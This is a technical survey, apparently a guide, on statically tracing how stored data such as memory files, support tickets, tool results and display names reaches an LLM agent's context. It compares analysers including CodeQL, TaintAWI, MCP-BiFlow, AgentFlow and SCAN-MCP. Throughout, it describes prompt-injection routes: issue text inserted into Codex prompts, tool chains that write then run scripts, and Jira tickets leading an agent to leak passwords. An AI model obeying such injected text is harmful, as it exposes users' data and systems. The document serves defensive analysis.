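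LangGraph namespaces identify stored data less precisely than names in a database do. A LangGraph search matches namespaces by prefix, so a search under "alice" also returns items saved under "alice, memories" and "alice, preferences". An analysis that required identical namespaces would miss those flows. The user's ID is also normally a variable, so the code shows that some user's memories reach the context, but not whether one user's memories can reach another user's session. A search also returns only ten items by default and silently omits the rest, so a particular memory may reach the context in some searches but not others, even though the path exists in the code.

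### Free text, vector indexes and writes chosen by a model

LangGraph can also run a vector search over memories, in which case the code doesn't specify which items to retrieve. The results depend on the wording of the query and the contents of the store. Static analysis can't predict either, so it must treat every item the search covers as a possible result.

In other systems, a model also decides what to write. Mem0, a memory component, extracts facts from conversations and stores them for later searches. According to *SAGE* (2026), a language model compares each new fact with the most similar stored ones and chooses whether to add it, update an existing memory, delete one or do nothing. The developer's code contains only a general call to `add()`, which shows that conversation text can enter the store but not which memory it will change.

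*Memory-R2* (2026) describes a memory manager that works in a similar way. The software generates each new memory's ID, and the manager receives a list of existing memories that might be related. The manager's prompt includes a warning that the list comes from a similarity search and may include memories on unrelated topics. An ID in such a store is a poor guide to where a memory's text came from, because a later update can put words from a different conversation under the same ID.

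It is just as hard to tell from the code what a memory system will delete. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Mem0 on 385 cases that check whether a memory system forgets what it should. When someone made one statement and later replaced it with another, Mem0's model tended to keep both. Turning the model on lowered the score by 30 to 90 percentage points in five categories that test precise deletion. The tests didn't use the model that Mem0's developers had tuned it for, so the loss may be smaller in normal use. Still, a correction may not remove the old fact from the agent's future context.

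The hardest case is a general-purpose tool, such as one that writes any file or runs any SQL query. When a program builds a query at run time, its code still contains fragments of the query, and STaint's model can often work out the rest from them. With a general query tool, the agent's model writes the whole query during the session, so the code contains no fragments to work from. The developer can only determine an outer limit on the data the tool could reach, by checking which folders it can open or which tables its database account can read and change.

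For all these stores, the analysis has to match whole stores instead of fields. *AgentFlow* (2026), a static analyser for agent programs, does this for shared memory. If one agent writes to a memory object and another reads from it, *AgentFlow* records a possible flow between them, whatever the content. This over-approximation works reasonably well when a program has many small stores and poorly when everything goes into one.

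The support agent's six paths show how far each kind of matching gets:

| Path | What identifies the data in the code | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|
| P1: memory file | A fixed file name | Match for the whole file |
| P2: ticket text | A table and column | Match for the column |
| P3: help articles | Only the name of the index | Match for the whole index |
| P4: application logs | Nothing the developer can read | No match |
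| P5: display name | A table and column | Match for the column |
| P6: ticket text, summarised into the memory file | A table and column, then a file name | Two separate matches |

For P6, matching shows that ticket text reaches the agent and that whatever the agent writes to the memory file comes back in later sessions. No column or file name connects the model's summary to the ticket, so the analysis can join the two matches into one path only by assuming that the model included information from the ticket in its summary.

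## Analysing the code of individual tools and prompts

Matching writes to reads shows that a ticket or a display name can come out of the database, but not where it goes next. To find out, a developer can run a taint analysis that starts at the read and treats the context window as the sink. In the support agent, the display name on path P5 enters the context through code that builds the system prompt, while the ticket text on path P2 enters as a tool's return value. Few analysers recognise both system prompts and tool return values as sinks, so a developer will probably need more than one analyser.

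### Prompt arguments as sinks

CodeQL is the engine behind GitHub's code scanning service. Each CodeQL query looks for one type of flaw, often by following data from a source to a sink. GitHub added an experimental prompt injection query for Python in February 2026, according to its *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). In July, it added a query for JavaScript and TypeScript, `js/system-prompt-injection`, according to its *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026).

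The July query looks for user-controlled data in a system prompt or in the description of a tool, as GitHub's *System prompt injection* explains. It recognises the functions that popular libraries provide for calling a model, and it knows which of their arguments carry instructions. The contributor who wrote it, under the username BazookaMusic, published an early version of the code. These are the main sinks in BazookaMusic (2026), in *Add prompt injection detection (CWE-1427) for OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google GenAI SDKs*:

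| Library | Arguments that count as sinks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | `instructions`, and messages with the system or developer role |
| OpenAI Agents | An agent's `instructions` and `handoffDescription`, and tool descriptions |
| Anthropic | `system` |
| Google GenAI | `systemInstruction` |

A handoff description helps one agent decide when to pass work to another. The early version also counted text that a program puts into the model's past messages. Counting this text is useful for stored conversations, because a program that reloads one usually sends the model's old replies back to it.

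These sinks don't cover ordinary user-role messages or the results of tool calls, which are two large parts of the context. To fix an alert, GitHub recommends moving the user's text from the system prompt into a user-role message. This clears the alert and gives the text less authority, but the model still receives it.

A second query covers user-role messages. Programs are often supposed to put user text there, so the query has a low precision rating, which keeps it out of GitHub's standard query sets. *Prompt injection detection for python* (BazookaMusic, 2026) proposed Python versions of both queries and tested them on real applications. They produced 86 alerts, 83 of them for user-role messages. An AI model, Opus, read the source code behind each alert and judged 85 to be real flows. The standard set alone would have produced only the other three alerts, so it makes sense to switch on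 the second query when mapping context paths, despite its rating. The trial measured precision but not how many flows the queries missed.

### Which stores count as sources

CodeQL groups its sources into "threat models", which a developer can switch on or off. According to GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript*, only `remote`, which covers network requests and responses, is on by default. Another, `local`, includes files, command-line arguments, environment variables and database reads. JavaScript also has a separate category, `database-access-result`.

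The early code for the prompt query uses the sources that the current configuration enables. The developer therefore has to enable file and database reads separately, for instance with GitHub's `--threat-model` command-line option.

The setting decides whether CodeQL finds P5. Suppose the support agent builds its system prompt in JavaScript:

```javascript
// build_prompt.js: runs at the start of every session
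const [rows] = await db.query(
  "SELECT display_name FROM customers WHERE id = ?", [customerId]);
const name = rows[0].display_name;

const reply = await client.messages.create({
  model: MODEL,
  max_tokens: 1024,
  system: "You are helping " + name + " with a support request.",
  messages: conversation,
});
```

With the default setting, the query recognises `system` as a sink but finds no source for it, so CodeQL reports nothing. The customer typed the name into a web form, which would count as a `remote` source, but that happened in another file and CodeQL does not trace the name back through the database. If the developer enables `database-access-result`, the rows become a source and CodeQL reports the path from them through `name` into the system prompt. Enabling `local` alone may not be enough, because GitHub lists this JavaScript category outside `local`.

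A clean scan with default settings is therefore no evidence that stored data stays out of the system prompt. But turning on all database reads also flags data that only employees can edit. The developer can sort the alerts using the earlier matching of writes to reads. Another option is to leave the general setting off and mark individual functions as sources. If a package called `customer-store` had a function that returned display names, this entry in a CodeQL configuration file would do it:

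```yaml
- ["customer-store", "Member[getDisplayName].ReturnValue", "remote"]
```

The entry specifies the package, the value to mark and the type of source. Because the type is `remote`, the query uses the source by default. Developers can add sinks in a similar way, which helps if their agent calls a model through a library CodeQL doesn't recognise. GitHub still labels this feature a beta.

CodeQL can sometimes follow data through a database without any of this. In the Python trial, two alerts came from PostHog, a product analytics program. An outside service sends PostHog transcripts of user interviews, and PostHog saves them using a library that represents database rows as objects in the program. Later it loads the summaries and puts them in a prompt. In both alerts, CodeQL traced the data from the incoming web request through the database to the prompt. The system-prompt query would have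 missed these flows because the prompt was a user-role message.

### Repository text in automated workflows

Some prompts are in configuration files instead of ordinary program code. For example, GitHub Actions runs automated workflows when something happens in a code repository, such as someone opening an issue. The configuration file that defines a workflow can insert the issue's text directly into an agent's prompt.

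*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) presents TaintAWI, an analyser for these files. Its sources are text that outsiders can write, including issues, comments, pull request descriptions, branch names and commit messages. One group of sinks is the prompt inputs of "actions", which are reusable workflow components. Unlike CodeQL's system-prompt query, TaintAWI treats user prompts as sinks as well as system prompts.

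One of Wang and colleagues' examples comes from OpenAI's Codex repository. When someone opened an issue, a workflow inserted its title and body into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels for it. The action could restrict who was allowed to trigger the agent, but the workflow allowed everyone. Of the 1,033 AI-related actions they examined, 453 accepted a prompt and only 21 had an explicit control over who could trigger them.

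TaintAWI reported 519 possible vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows. Wang and colleagues confirmed that 496 were exploitable, a precision of 95.6%, and 343 of those were previously unknown. Some of the reports involve data that passes through the model into a later script. For those, TaintAWI treats the model's output as tainted whenever the prompt is.

TaintAWI drops a path if the workflow requires a maintainer's approval or lets only trusted people start it. This rule suits a search for attacks that a stranger can launch alone. A developer mapping context paths would need to change it to keep these paths, because a stranger's words still enter the context when a maintainer approves a run on the stranger's issue.

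TaintAWI also depends on the workflow file passing the text to the agent. If the prompt contains only an issue number and an instruction to look it up, the agent fetches the text itself with a command, so the file contains no flow of issue text to follow. The text arrives as a tool result, and finding that path requires analysing the tool.

### Tool return values as sinks

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a static analyser for MCP server code. On the request side, it looks for tool-call arguments that reach a sensitive operation, such as running a system command. On the return side, it looks for outside content that ends up in the tool's result. The return side is more useful for mapping context paths, because a tool's result normally goes into the context window.

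Their running example is a tool called `fetch_html`, which downloads a web page and returns its HTML. The code below is a simplified version with different names and an added line that writes to a debugging log:

```javascript
async function onToolCall(call) {
  const args = checkArguments(call.arguments);
  if (call.name === "fetch_html") return fetchHtml(args);
  throw new Error("Unknown tool");
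}

async function fetchHtml(args) {
  const response = await download(args.url);
  const page = await response.text();
  debugLog(page);
  const shortPage = shorten(page, args.maxLength);
  return { content: [{ type: "text", text: shortPage }] };
}
```

**Finding the entry points.** The analyser must first determine which code runs when an agent calls a tool. This is difficult because servers register their tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python servers and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers. In 54 of the Python servers, a marker directly above a function identified it as a tool. In 44 of the JavaScript and TypeScript servers, one handler received all calls and chose a function by the tool's name, as `onToolCall` does above.

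MCP-BiFlow collects evidence of which tools the server advertises and how it routes calls to them, then matches the two by tool name. The result for each tool is an entry point ⟨*t*, *h*, *r*⟩, where *t* is the tool's name, *h* is the function that implements the tool, and *r* is the branch of the handler that leads to that function. Here, *t* is `fetch_html`, *h* is `fetchHtml`, and *r* is the branch that checks for that name. Including the branch stops the analysis from mixing up data from different tools that share a handler.

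**Marking sources and sinks.** The return-side source is external content, meaning anything the server fetches or reads from outside its own code. MCP-BiFlow recognises several forms automatically, including network responses, file contents, the output of other programs, Git logs and Kubernetes pod logs. If the code wraps or renames the content so that its origin is unclear, MCP-BiFlow uses a language model to classify it as external or not from the relevant lines. In the example, the source is `response.text()` and the sink is the value that `fetchHtml` returns.

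**Following the data.** MCP-BiFlow carries taint through assignments, object fields, function calls and return values. If a function builds a result object around a tainted value, the whole object becomes tainted. The analyser searches forward from the external sources, *S*ₑₓₜ, to find everything they can affect. It also searches backward from the returned value, *K*ᵣₑₜ, to find everything that contributes to it. Possible paths lie where the two sets overlap:

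*I*ᵣₑₜ = *R*ᶠ(*S*ₑₓₜ) ∩ *R*ᵇ(*K*ᵣₑₜ)

*R*ᶠ is the set of values that the forward search reaches, and *R*ᵇ is the set that the backward search reaches. For the simplified code, the two searches give these results:

| Value | Forward from the download | Backward from the result | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `page` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `shortPage` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The returned object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
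| The copy sent to the debugging log | Yes | No | No |
| `args.maxLength` | No | Yes | No |
| The fixed label `"text"` | No | Yes | No |

The forward search alone would include the debugging log, which the tool doesn't return. The backward search alone would include a fixed label and a length limit, neither of which came from the web page. The overlap between the two searches is the page's route from the download to the tool's result.

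**Checking the path.** MCP-BiFlow's last step removes paths that a check in the code makes safe, then merges reports with the same cause. The real `fetch_html` blocks downloads from private network addresses. MCP-BiFlow records that check but keeps the request-side path from the tool's `url` argument to the download. The check has no effect on the return side, because a page from a permitted address can contain any text.

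In a context map, the row for the tool that fetches web pages should state that it can return text from any public website. This return-side result is a normal entry in the map, though it would hardly surprise someone hunting vulnerabilities, because the tool has to return the pages it fetches.

### What the results measure

Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and it found 30 of them (93.8%). CodeQL found 1, mostly because its default queries didn't treat MCP tool arguments as sources or returned results as sinks. The general-purpose scanner Semgrep found 8, and Snyk Code, a commercial product that recognises some types of MCP server, found 10. MCPScan, which was designed for MCP, found 11, although several of the cases were outside its scope.

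MCP-BiFlow's 93.8% recall does not measure how well it finds stored data entering the context. The results table marks all 32 cases as request-side. Eight of them also have a return-side part, including the Kubernetes log flaw, CVE-2025-53355, but none involves only outside content reaching the agent. Public security advisories usually describe a harmful operation, such as running an attacker's command, so a benchmark built from them will contain few cases where a tool only returned text.

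The paper's text and table give different lists of the two cases MCP-BiFlow missed. Both lists include CVE-2025-61685, a flaw in the agent framework Mastra. The second miss in the text is CVE-2025-65513, the `fetch_html` flaw from the running example, but the table marks that flaw as found and instead shows a miss in a server for Apple's Xcode. According to the text, MCP-BiFlow missed the `fetch_html` flaw because of how the code unpacks the tool's arguments. If that is right, the return-side path could still have been visible, since it starts at the downloaded page.

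Hou and colleagues also ran the analyser on 15,452 repositories of MCP servers. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of possible vulnerabilities in 424 servers. A manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. All 118 end in a harmful operation: 111 in code execution, five in database queries and two in network requests. As with the benchmark, none of them is simply a tool returning outside text.

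The rejected groups may also include harmful context paths. Reviewers rejected 53 in the first round because the target was effectively fixed or came from the server's configuration. If a server always downloads from the same address, a user can't redirect it, but the server may still pass the downloaded text to the agent, which lets whoever controls that address write to the agent's context.

In one confirmed case, a server called search-solodit-mcp, which fetches public reports about software vulnerabilities, parsed the downloaded data by running it as code. This would let a malicious report take over the machine. The server then returned the report's text to the agent. Using an ordinary data parser instead would fix the vulnerability, but text written by strangers would still enter the agent's context.

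In a separate count of individual findings, reviewers confirmed 424 from the full analyser, 287 without the step that finds tool entry points, and 324 without the language model's help in identifying sources. These two steps matter most, so a developer adapting another analyser to MCP servers should probably start with them before spending time on more elaborate rules for following data.

MCP-BiFlow can miss tools that the server creates while running, and it doesn't directly cover malicious text in tool descriptions, so a map would need other ways to fill these gaps. Descriptions enter the context too, so their origin needs its own check. CodeQL's system-prompt query handles descriptions in the OpenAI Agents library, and a developer could add a sink for the function that registers tools on an MCP server.

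### The ticket text and the display name

In the support agent, these methods find P2 and P5. For P5, the developer enables database reads in CodeQL, which then reports a path from the `display_name` column to the system prompt. The earlier matching step showed that customers write to that column, so the two results together cover the whole route from the web form to the context.

For P2, the analyser first has to recognise that the code in `open_ticket.py` belongs to a tool. It then searches backward from `return row["body"]` to the SELECT command. The developer should check that the analyser treats this database read as a source. Hou and colleagues list remote databases among the places where an attacker might put text, but database rows aren't in their list of content that MCP-BiFlow recognises automatically. Once the read counts as a source, the path runs from `tickets.body` to the tool's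 return value, and matching identifies the customer who wrote the ticket.

The P2 result covers only what happens inside the tool. The agent program receives the ticket text and controls what happens to it next, which may include passing it to another tool before the model sees it.

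## Analysing the agent program and combinations of tools

Analysing a single tool shows what it returns, but the agent program decides where that result goes and what else enters the context. Conventional analysers follow data between functions with the help of a call graph, which records which functions call which others. In agent programs, many of the links that matter never appear as calls. Here is the support agent in a simplified, made-up framework:

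```python
memory = MemoryStore("memory-file")
articles = SearchIndex("help-articles")
app_logs = RemoteServer("vendor-logs")

@tool
def open_ticket(ticket_id): ...

support = Agent(
    instructions=build_prompt(customer_id),
    tools=[open_ticket, app_logs],
    memory=[memory, articles],
)
run(support, request)
```

The developer declares `open_ticket` and `memory` as settings of the agent, and the framework loads the memory and offers the tool to the model. `open_ticket` runs only if the model requests it during a session. No line of this program calls `open_ticket` or reads `memory`, so a call graph would show the call to `Agent(...)` but none of the routes from a store to the context.

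The same gap exists between tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of the scripts it runs, so an attacker can save a script with the first tool and run it with the second. Even a call graph built from the full source code of both tools contains no link between them, because neither calls the other and the link depends on a model or user choosing to run one after the other.

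### A dependency graph for agent programs

*AgentFlow*, the analyser that matches writes and reads of shared memory objects, recovers the links that a framework declares. It represents a program as a graph with six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory states and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve an action. One set of edges records which components belong to which agent. Another records which tools an agent can call and which agents it can hand work to. A third set, the most useful for context paths, records how data can move:

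| From | To | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Agent | Instructions |
| Agent | Capability | Arguments of a tool call |
| Capability | Agent | Result of a tool call |
| Agent | Agent | Messages and handed-over tasks |
| Agent | Memory | Data the agent writes |
| Memory | Agent | Data the agent reads |

The paper's example has a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. They share a session, which the framework keeps in a database file. The graph has a write edge from the research agent to the session and a read edge from the session to the operations agent, forming the path *a*₁ → *s* → *a*₂. If a single agent both writes to a memory and reads from it, the path is a loop, *a* → *s* → *a*, and text from one session can return in the next.

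To build the graph, *AgentFlow* first looks for known constructs, such as the code that creates an agent or marks a function as a tool. It then traces each name back to its definition. In the support agent, this would connect `memory` in the agent's settings to the store created on the first line.

It recognises 143 constructs from five Python frameworks or families: 48 from the OpenAI Agents SDK, 31 from Semantic Kernel, 27 from LangChain and LangGraph, 22 from LlamaIndex and 15 from CrewAI. Of the 143, 32 describe how data moves, and only three of those belong to LangChain and LangGraph. A framework may need few such constructs, but a developer who uses LangGraph should still check its memory links by hand.

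### Querying the graph for stores

The two published queries list each agent's components and find prompts that can influence sensitive tools. Other static analysers for agents check such things as workflow structure, sandboxing and privacy leaks, according to an overview in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). A developer who wants context paths can write a new query for the same graph:

*Inputs* = {(*x*, *a*) | *x* ∈ *Memory* ∪ *Capabilities*, *a* ∈ *Agents*, *x* ⇝ *a*}

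The symbol ⇝ means that a route of one or more data edges leads from *x* to *a*. The query lists every memory and every capability from which data can reach an agent. It must include capabilities because the graph has no edges between capabilities and memory. If a tool reads a database, the graph omits the database, and the tool is the only sign that a store may exist. The query should also print each route in full, since two routes can start and end at the same nodes.

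For the support agent, the results would be:

| Path | Route in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1: memory file | Memory → agent | Found |
| P2: ticket text | `open_ticket` → agent | Tool found, store hidden |
| P3: help articles | Index → agent | Found |
| P4: application logs | Vendor's server → agent | Server found, stores behind it unknown |
| P5: display name | None from a memory or capability | Not found |
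| P6: ticket text in the memory file | `open_ticket` → agent → memory → agent | Possible path |

The earlier analysis of the tool's code identifies the store missing from P2. P3 appears as a store only because this program declares the index as memory. If the developer had wrapped the index in a search tool, it would be hidden like the ticket table. P4 needs an entry such as "vendor's log server, stores unknown".

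P5 is missing because the display name enters through `build_prompt`, which is ordinary code. Adding prompts to the query would show that a prompt reaches the agent, but not that part of the prompt comes from a database column. CodeQL's prompt query can find that connection.

P6 now appears as a single route, but only a possible one, because the graph can't show whether the agent's summary keeps anything from the ticket.

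### Over-approximating the model's choices

A static analysis can't predict which tools a model will call or what arguments it will pass. *AgentFlow* therefore includes every tool call and transfer between agents that the program permits. It also treats any data that reaches an agent as able to flow into anything the agent writes.

Assuming that an agent might copy anything it reads to anywhere it can write is cautious, but it can make the graph uninformative. If one agent can read ten stores and write to four others, the graph contains 40 possible routes from one store to another, all based on that assumption. The graph is more informative when the program divides the work between several agents with separate memories, because a missing edge then rules out a route.

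Shared tools can also produce false routes. If two agents use the same calculator and the graph has one node for it, the query can follow data from the first agent's memory into the calculator and out to the second agent. The developer can rule out this route by checking that the calculator returns only numbers and keeps nothing between calls.

As with TaintAWI, the developer should keep routes that need a person's approval.

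### How well the graph matches real programs

The graph can also produce an agent bill of materials, which lists an agent's components and the links between them. This list could serve as a first draft of the inventory of stores. *AgentFlow* compared its tool with three others on 100 programs. Its tool analysed 98 of the programs and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links, 36 of which connected an agent to a memory. One of the other tools listed 3,615 components but no links, and none of the three reported a link between an agent and a memory. These counts don't measure how many of the reported components and links are correct.

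The 98 programs yielded only 37 memory objects. Many agents probably keep their data in ordinary files and databases that they access through tools, and the graph doesn't count these stores as memory. A short list of memories in a bill of materials therefore doesn't mean that an agent has few data stores.

The largest test covered 5,399 Python programs from GitHub, 3,823 of which used LangChain or LangGraph. The analyser searched them for prompt-to-tool risks, in which text from a prompt can influence a sensitive action such as sending a message or running a command. It reported such risks in 238 programs. The researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73.

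Of the 27 false reports, 25 described a real flow of data to a tool that was less dangerous than the analyser had assumed. Thirteen of those reports involved tools that only read local files, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted calculators. The flow was therefore valid in 98 of the 100 reports. A developer mapping context paths would still want to keep the file and database tools, because stored data enters the context when a tool reads it.

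The researchers also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no reported risk, and found nine risks that the analyser had missed. The main causes were:

- custom wrappers around system commands;
- tools attached while the program runs, or custom code for coordinating agents;
- LangGraph's own ways of connecting state and tools;
- custom wrappers that combine several tools.

These figures concern data going from prompts into tools, so they don't measure how well the graph finds stores that feed the context. The nine misses come from a sample of agents without reports, so they don't give a recall figure either. Some causes of the misses would probably hide paths into the context too. For example, if the program attaches a tool while running, the graph may lack both the call to the tool and its result.

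*AgentFlow* covers only programs that developers wrote with one of the supported frameworks, so it also excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, as well as agents that people assemble in low-code builders.

Another analyser often loses the link between data and its source where a program uses external tools. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) searched 67 agent repositories for sensitive operations and traced the data in each operation back to a possible source. The analyser found a source for 41.15% of the 23,866 operations, but for only 11.28% of the calls to external tools. These percentages aren't recall, because some operations have no such source to find. The analysis also stays close to each operation and doesn't treat the context window as a sink, which limits its direct use for mapping.

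### Tools that share a store

A graph of the agent program treats each tool as a single node, so it can't show that one tool saves data that another later returns. Suppose the developer gives the support agent two more tools, `save_note` and `read_notes`. The agent could open a ticket, save part of it as a note and read the note in another customer's session. This would add a seventh context path to the example.

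*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependency in such a chain. In a direct dependency, the output of one tool becomes an argument of another, as when the model passes ticket text to `save_note`. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores something in a file, database record, index or cache, and another tool later reads or uses it, as `read_notes` does. Someone building a context map can use direct dependencies to find what can get into the store and indirect ones to find what can come back.

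Their analyser connects two tools directly if a field that one returns fits a parameter of the other, and indirectly if one can save data and the other can read or execute saved data. These rules produce many implausible chains, so a language model then discards those that an agent would be unlikely to follow in a realistic task. In a sample of 200 chains from 20 agent applications, 714 of 740 links were correct, and every link was correct in 183 chains.

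The final filter suits a search for attacks that happen within one task, but it could remove real context paths. An agent may save a note in March while handling a complaint and read it in June while answering a question about prices. Those two steps don't form a sensible task, but the note still connects them. A developer adapting the method should keep every plausible write-read pair, even if nobody would perform the two steps together.

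### The inter-tool graph of SCAN-MCP

SCAN-MCP, the analyser that Zha and colleagues built, examines all the tools on one MCP server. It finds the code behind each tool, then uses a language model to summarise the tool's purpose and list where its data comes from and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools (*A*, *B*), it then gives the model their names and summaries and asks two questions:

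- Could *A*'s output or side effects supply data to *B*, for example through a file, a temporary folder, a database record or shared state?
- Could *A* create a condition that *B* needs before it can run?

The order of the tools in a pair matters because `save_note` can supply `read_notes` with data, but `read_notes` doesn't change what `save_note` stores. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so one with 22 tools requires 462 comparisons.

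SCAN-MCP then joins the pairs into chains and keeps those that pass six filters:

1. The answer to at least one of the two questions is yes for every link.
2. The chain starts with a tool that takes in untrusted data.
3. It ends with a tool that can affect the server or expose data to the network.
4. The links form a continuous path that doesn't visit any tool twice.
5. At least one link carries data.
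6. The chain has at most three links, and so at most four tools.

The third filter would remove the chain that ends in `read_notes`, because reading a note does no damage by itself. For a context map, the developer should accept any final tool that returns stored data to the model. The limit of four tools may also need to rise. Four-tool chains make up 25.8% of SCAN-MCP's chain reports, which suggests that some longer chains exist.

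Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers and obtained 27,123 reports, including 8,422 about chains of tools. On a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains, and the researchers reproduced the predicted effect of 19 of them on an isolated machine. When they ran the last tool of each confirmed chain alone, none of the 19 effects occurred, so in these tests the harm depended on the combination.

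The 19 confirmed chains all had a harmful effect, so they measure the precision of attack reports. The precision of individual links is more relevant to mapping, and it was 98.39% when the researchers reviewed every link SCAN-MCP had kept in the sample. Both results may be less reliable for large servers. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all chain reports but none of the 20 the researchers tested.

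SCAN-MCP also cannot trace data flows between servers. If `open_ticket` and the two note tools ran on different servers, it would miss the chain from the ticket to the notes. It would have no code to analyse for the vendor's log server.

### Links across servers

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs for sets of tools from several servers, such as an office agent's messaging, email, notes and browser tools. Its analyser first checks whether the data type one function returns fits the input of another. A language model then uses the functions' descriptions and parameter names to judge whether the connection makes sense.

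The graphs were compared with 720 links that researchers had identified by hand across four agents. The analyser found 653 of them and reported 42 false ones, for a recall of 90.69% and a precision of 93.96%. Most of the 67 links it missed depended on something the function signatures didn't show, or on unusual data formats.

This is a rare measurement of recall for links between tools, but it may not apply to shared stores. The 720 links in the reference list were identified from the functions' inputs, outputs, descriptions and purposes. If two tools used the same file but this information didn't show it, their link could be missing from both the reference list and the graph.

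The number of links also depends heavily on how the question defines a link. *Firefly* (2026) asked a language model whether one tool's output could be used as, or transformed into, another's input. The resulting graph had about 83,000 links, an average of 88 possible next tools per tool. *ParaAgent* (2026) asked several models whether one tool required something from another or would normally follow it, and kept only links with a high enough combined score. After about 3.4 million judgements on pairs from 50,011 tools, it kept 147,503 links, or about three per tool. Both projects built their graphs to help agents use tools, not as security maps. For a context map, a broad question about shared data is safer than one about which tool normally comes next.

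### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis to find dangerous combinations of tools before an agent runs. Without needing the tools' code, the method models possible sequences of tools and labels each tool with properties, such as whether its output is trustworthy and whether it could send data to an attacker.

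Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two types of toxic flow. A data leak requires three kinds of tool:

- an untrusted content tool, whose output an attacker may have written;
- a private data tool, which gives the agent access to private data;
- a public sink tool, which can send data to an attacker or publish it.

A destructive flow requires a tool that brings in untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, by deleting files or sending money, for example. One tool may do both.

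In an example from Snyk Labs, an agent could read local files, make web requests, and read tickets that anyone could submit to Jira, a system for tracking work. The tickets were the untrusted content, the files might contain passwords, and the web requests could send those passwords out. The three tools didn't need to share a file or have matching data types, because the model could carry text from one to the next.

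The first two labels, untrusted content and private data, are the useful ones for a context map because they mark tools that can bring strangers' text and sensitive data into the context. A public sink affects how much harm could follow, but data can enter the context without one.

The approach also covers agents whose code the developer can't analyse. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the current scanner, finds the configuration files of products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, connects to their MCP servers and retrieves the tool descriptions. It starts local servers by running the commands in those files, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment. It also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis.

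### When descriptions and behaviour differ

A label based on a tool's description can be wrong if the description is wrong. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) tested a similar idea on 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model used each tool's name, description and input format to label whether the tool could fetch outside content, read private data or send data over the network. Compared with the judgements of three human reviewers, the labels had 85.5% precision and 98.0% recall.

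The reviewers also relied on the tools' descriptions, so those figures mainly show that the model interpreted the descriptions much as people did. This stage identified 5,666 potentially risky tools, but when the researchers ran them, they confirmed a risky capability in only 1,062. Some of the others may have failed because they needed outside services or a different environment. Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 882 could bring outside content or private data into the context.

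The three main approaches make different assumptions:

| Approach | What it needs | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentFlow* | Source code written with a supported framework | An agent may use every tool and memory it has, and pass on anything it reads | Stores behind tools, and custom structures |
| SCAN-MCP | Source code of one MCP server | A language model can recognise shared data from tool names and summaries | Links between servers, and chains of more than four tools |
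| Toxic flow analysis | Tool names and descriptions | Any tool may follow any other, and each description matches the tool's behaviour | The particular store a tool reads, and who writes to it |

The last assumption matters for the support agent's log server. A tool described as "returns recent application logs" might get a private data label, since logs can contain customer details. But the description doesn't show that a website visitor may be able to write part of a log entry, as happened with Google's cloud logs. The developer can correct the label using the inventory's "who can write" column if the vendor discloses what its server records.

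## Deciding whether data survives a model call

On path P6, the support agent summarises a ticket into its memory file, and static analysis can't show whether the summary contains any data from the ticket. The map therefore needs a rule for what happens to data inside a model call.

### Assuming that everything survives, or nothing

Suppose the agent's context contains data from five stores when it writes the summary: the memory file, the customer's display name, the ticket, some help articles and the application logs. The summary uses only the ticket.

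*AgentFlow* applies conservative merge, the rule that every input reaches the output. Under this rule, the summary gets marks from all five stores, and four of those marks are wrong. The agent loads the memory file in the next session, so the marks spread to whatever it writes then. After a few weeks, the map may show that anything the agent writes could have come from anything it has ever read. Security researchers call this label creep or taint explosion.

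Truncation is the opposite rule, that no input reaches the output. It removes the four wrong marks but also the right one, so P6 disappears and the map doesn't show that a customer's words can get into the memory file.

Systems that label data while an agent runs usually choose conservative merge, which gives the output of a model step the combined labels of its inputs. *SPA* (2026) and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) both use this rule, though the latter warns that it may be "overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls how labels move through LLMs an open problem and treats conservative merge as the only assumption currently available.

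### Summaries of a model call

Conventional analysers have a similar problem with library functions whose code is missing or too expensive to analyse. They rely on a data-flow summary, a short description of which inputs affect a function's output. For a model call, the inputs are placeholders, the slots in a prompt that the program fills with values such as a ticket or a search result. The summary lists the placeholders that the output uses. An analysis can then apply this rule:

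σ(*o*) = tainted ⇔ ∃*i*: reach(*p*ᵢ) ∧ σ(*p*ᵢ) = tainted

The output *o* is tainted if at least one tainted placeholder *p*ᵢ reaches it. A placeholder reaches the output if the output copies, rewrites or summarises the placeholder's content, or if that content determines a decision, a number or the output's format. Text can also change an agent's actions without any of its words appearing in the output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned search result that makes the agent call a different tool.

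A summary of this kind describes one recorded call, while a context path could occur in any call. One recorded summary that contains a ticket's complaint is enough to show that P6 is real. P6 should stay on the map even if the model ignored Tuesday's ticket, because the model may use Wednesday's. In that case, the developer can remove only the ticket's mark on that one memory entry.

### Five degrees of survival

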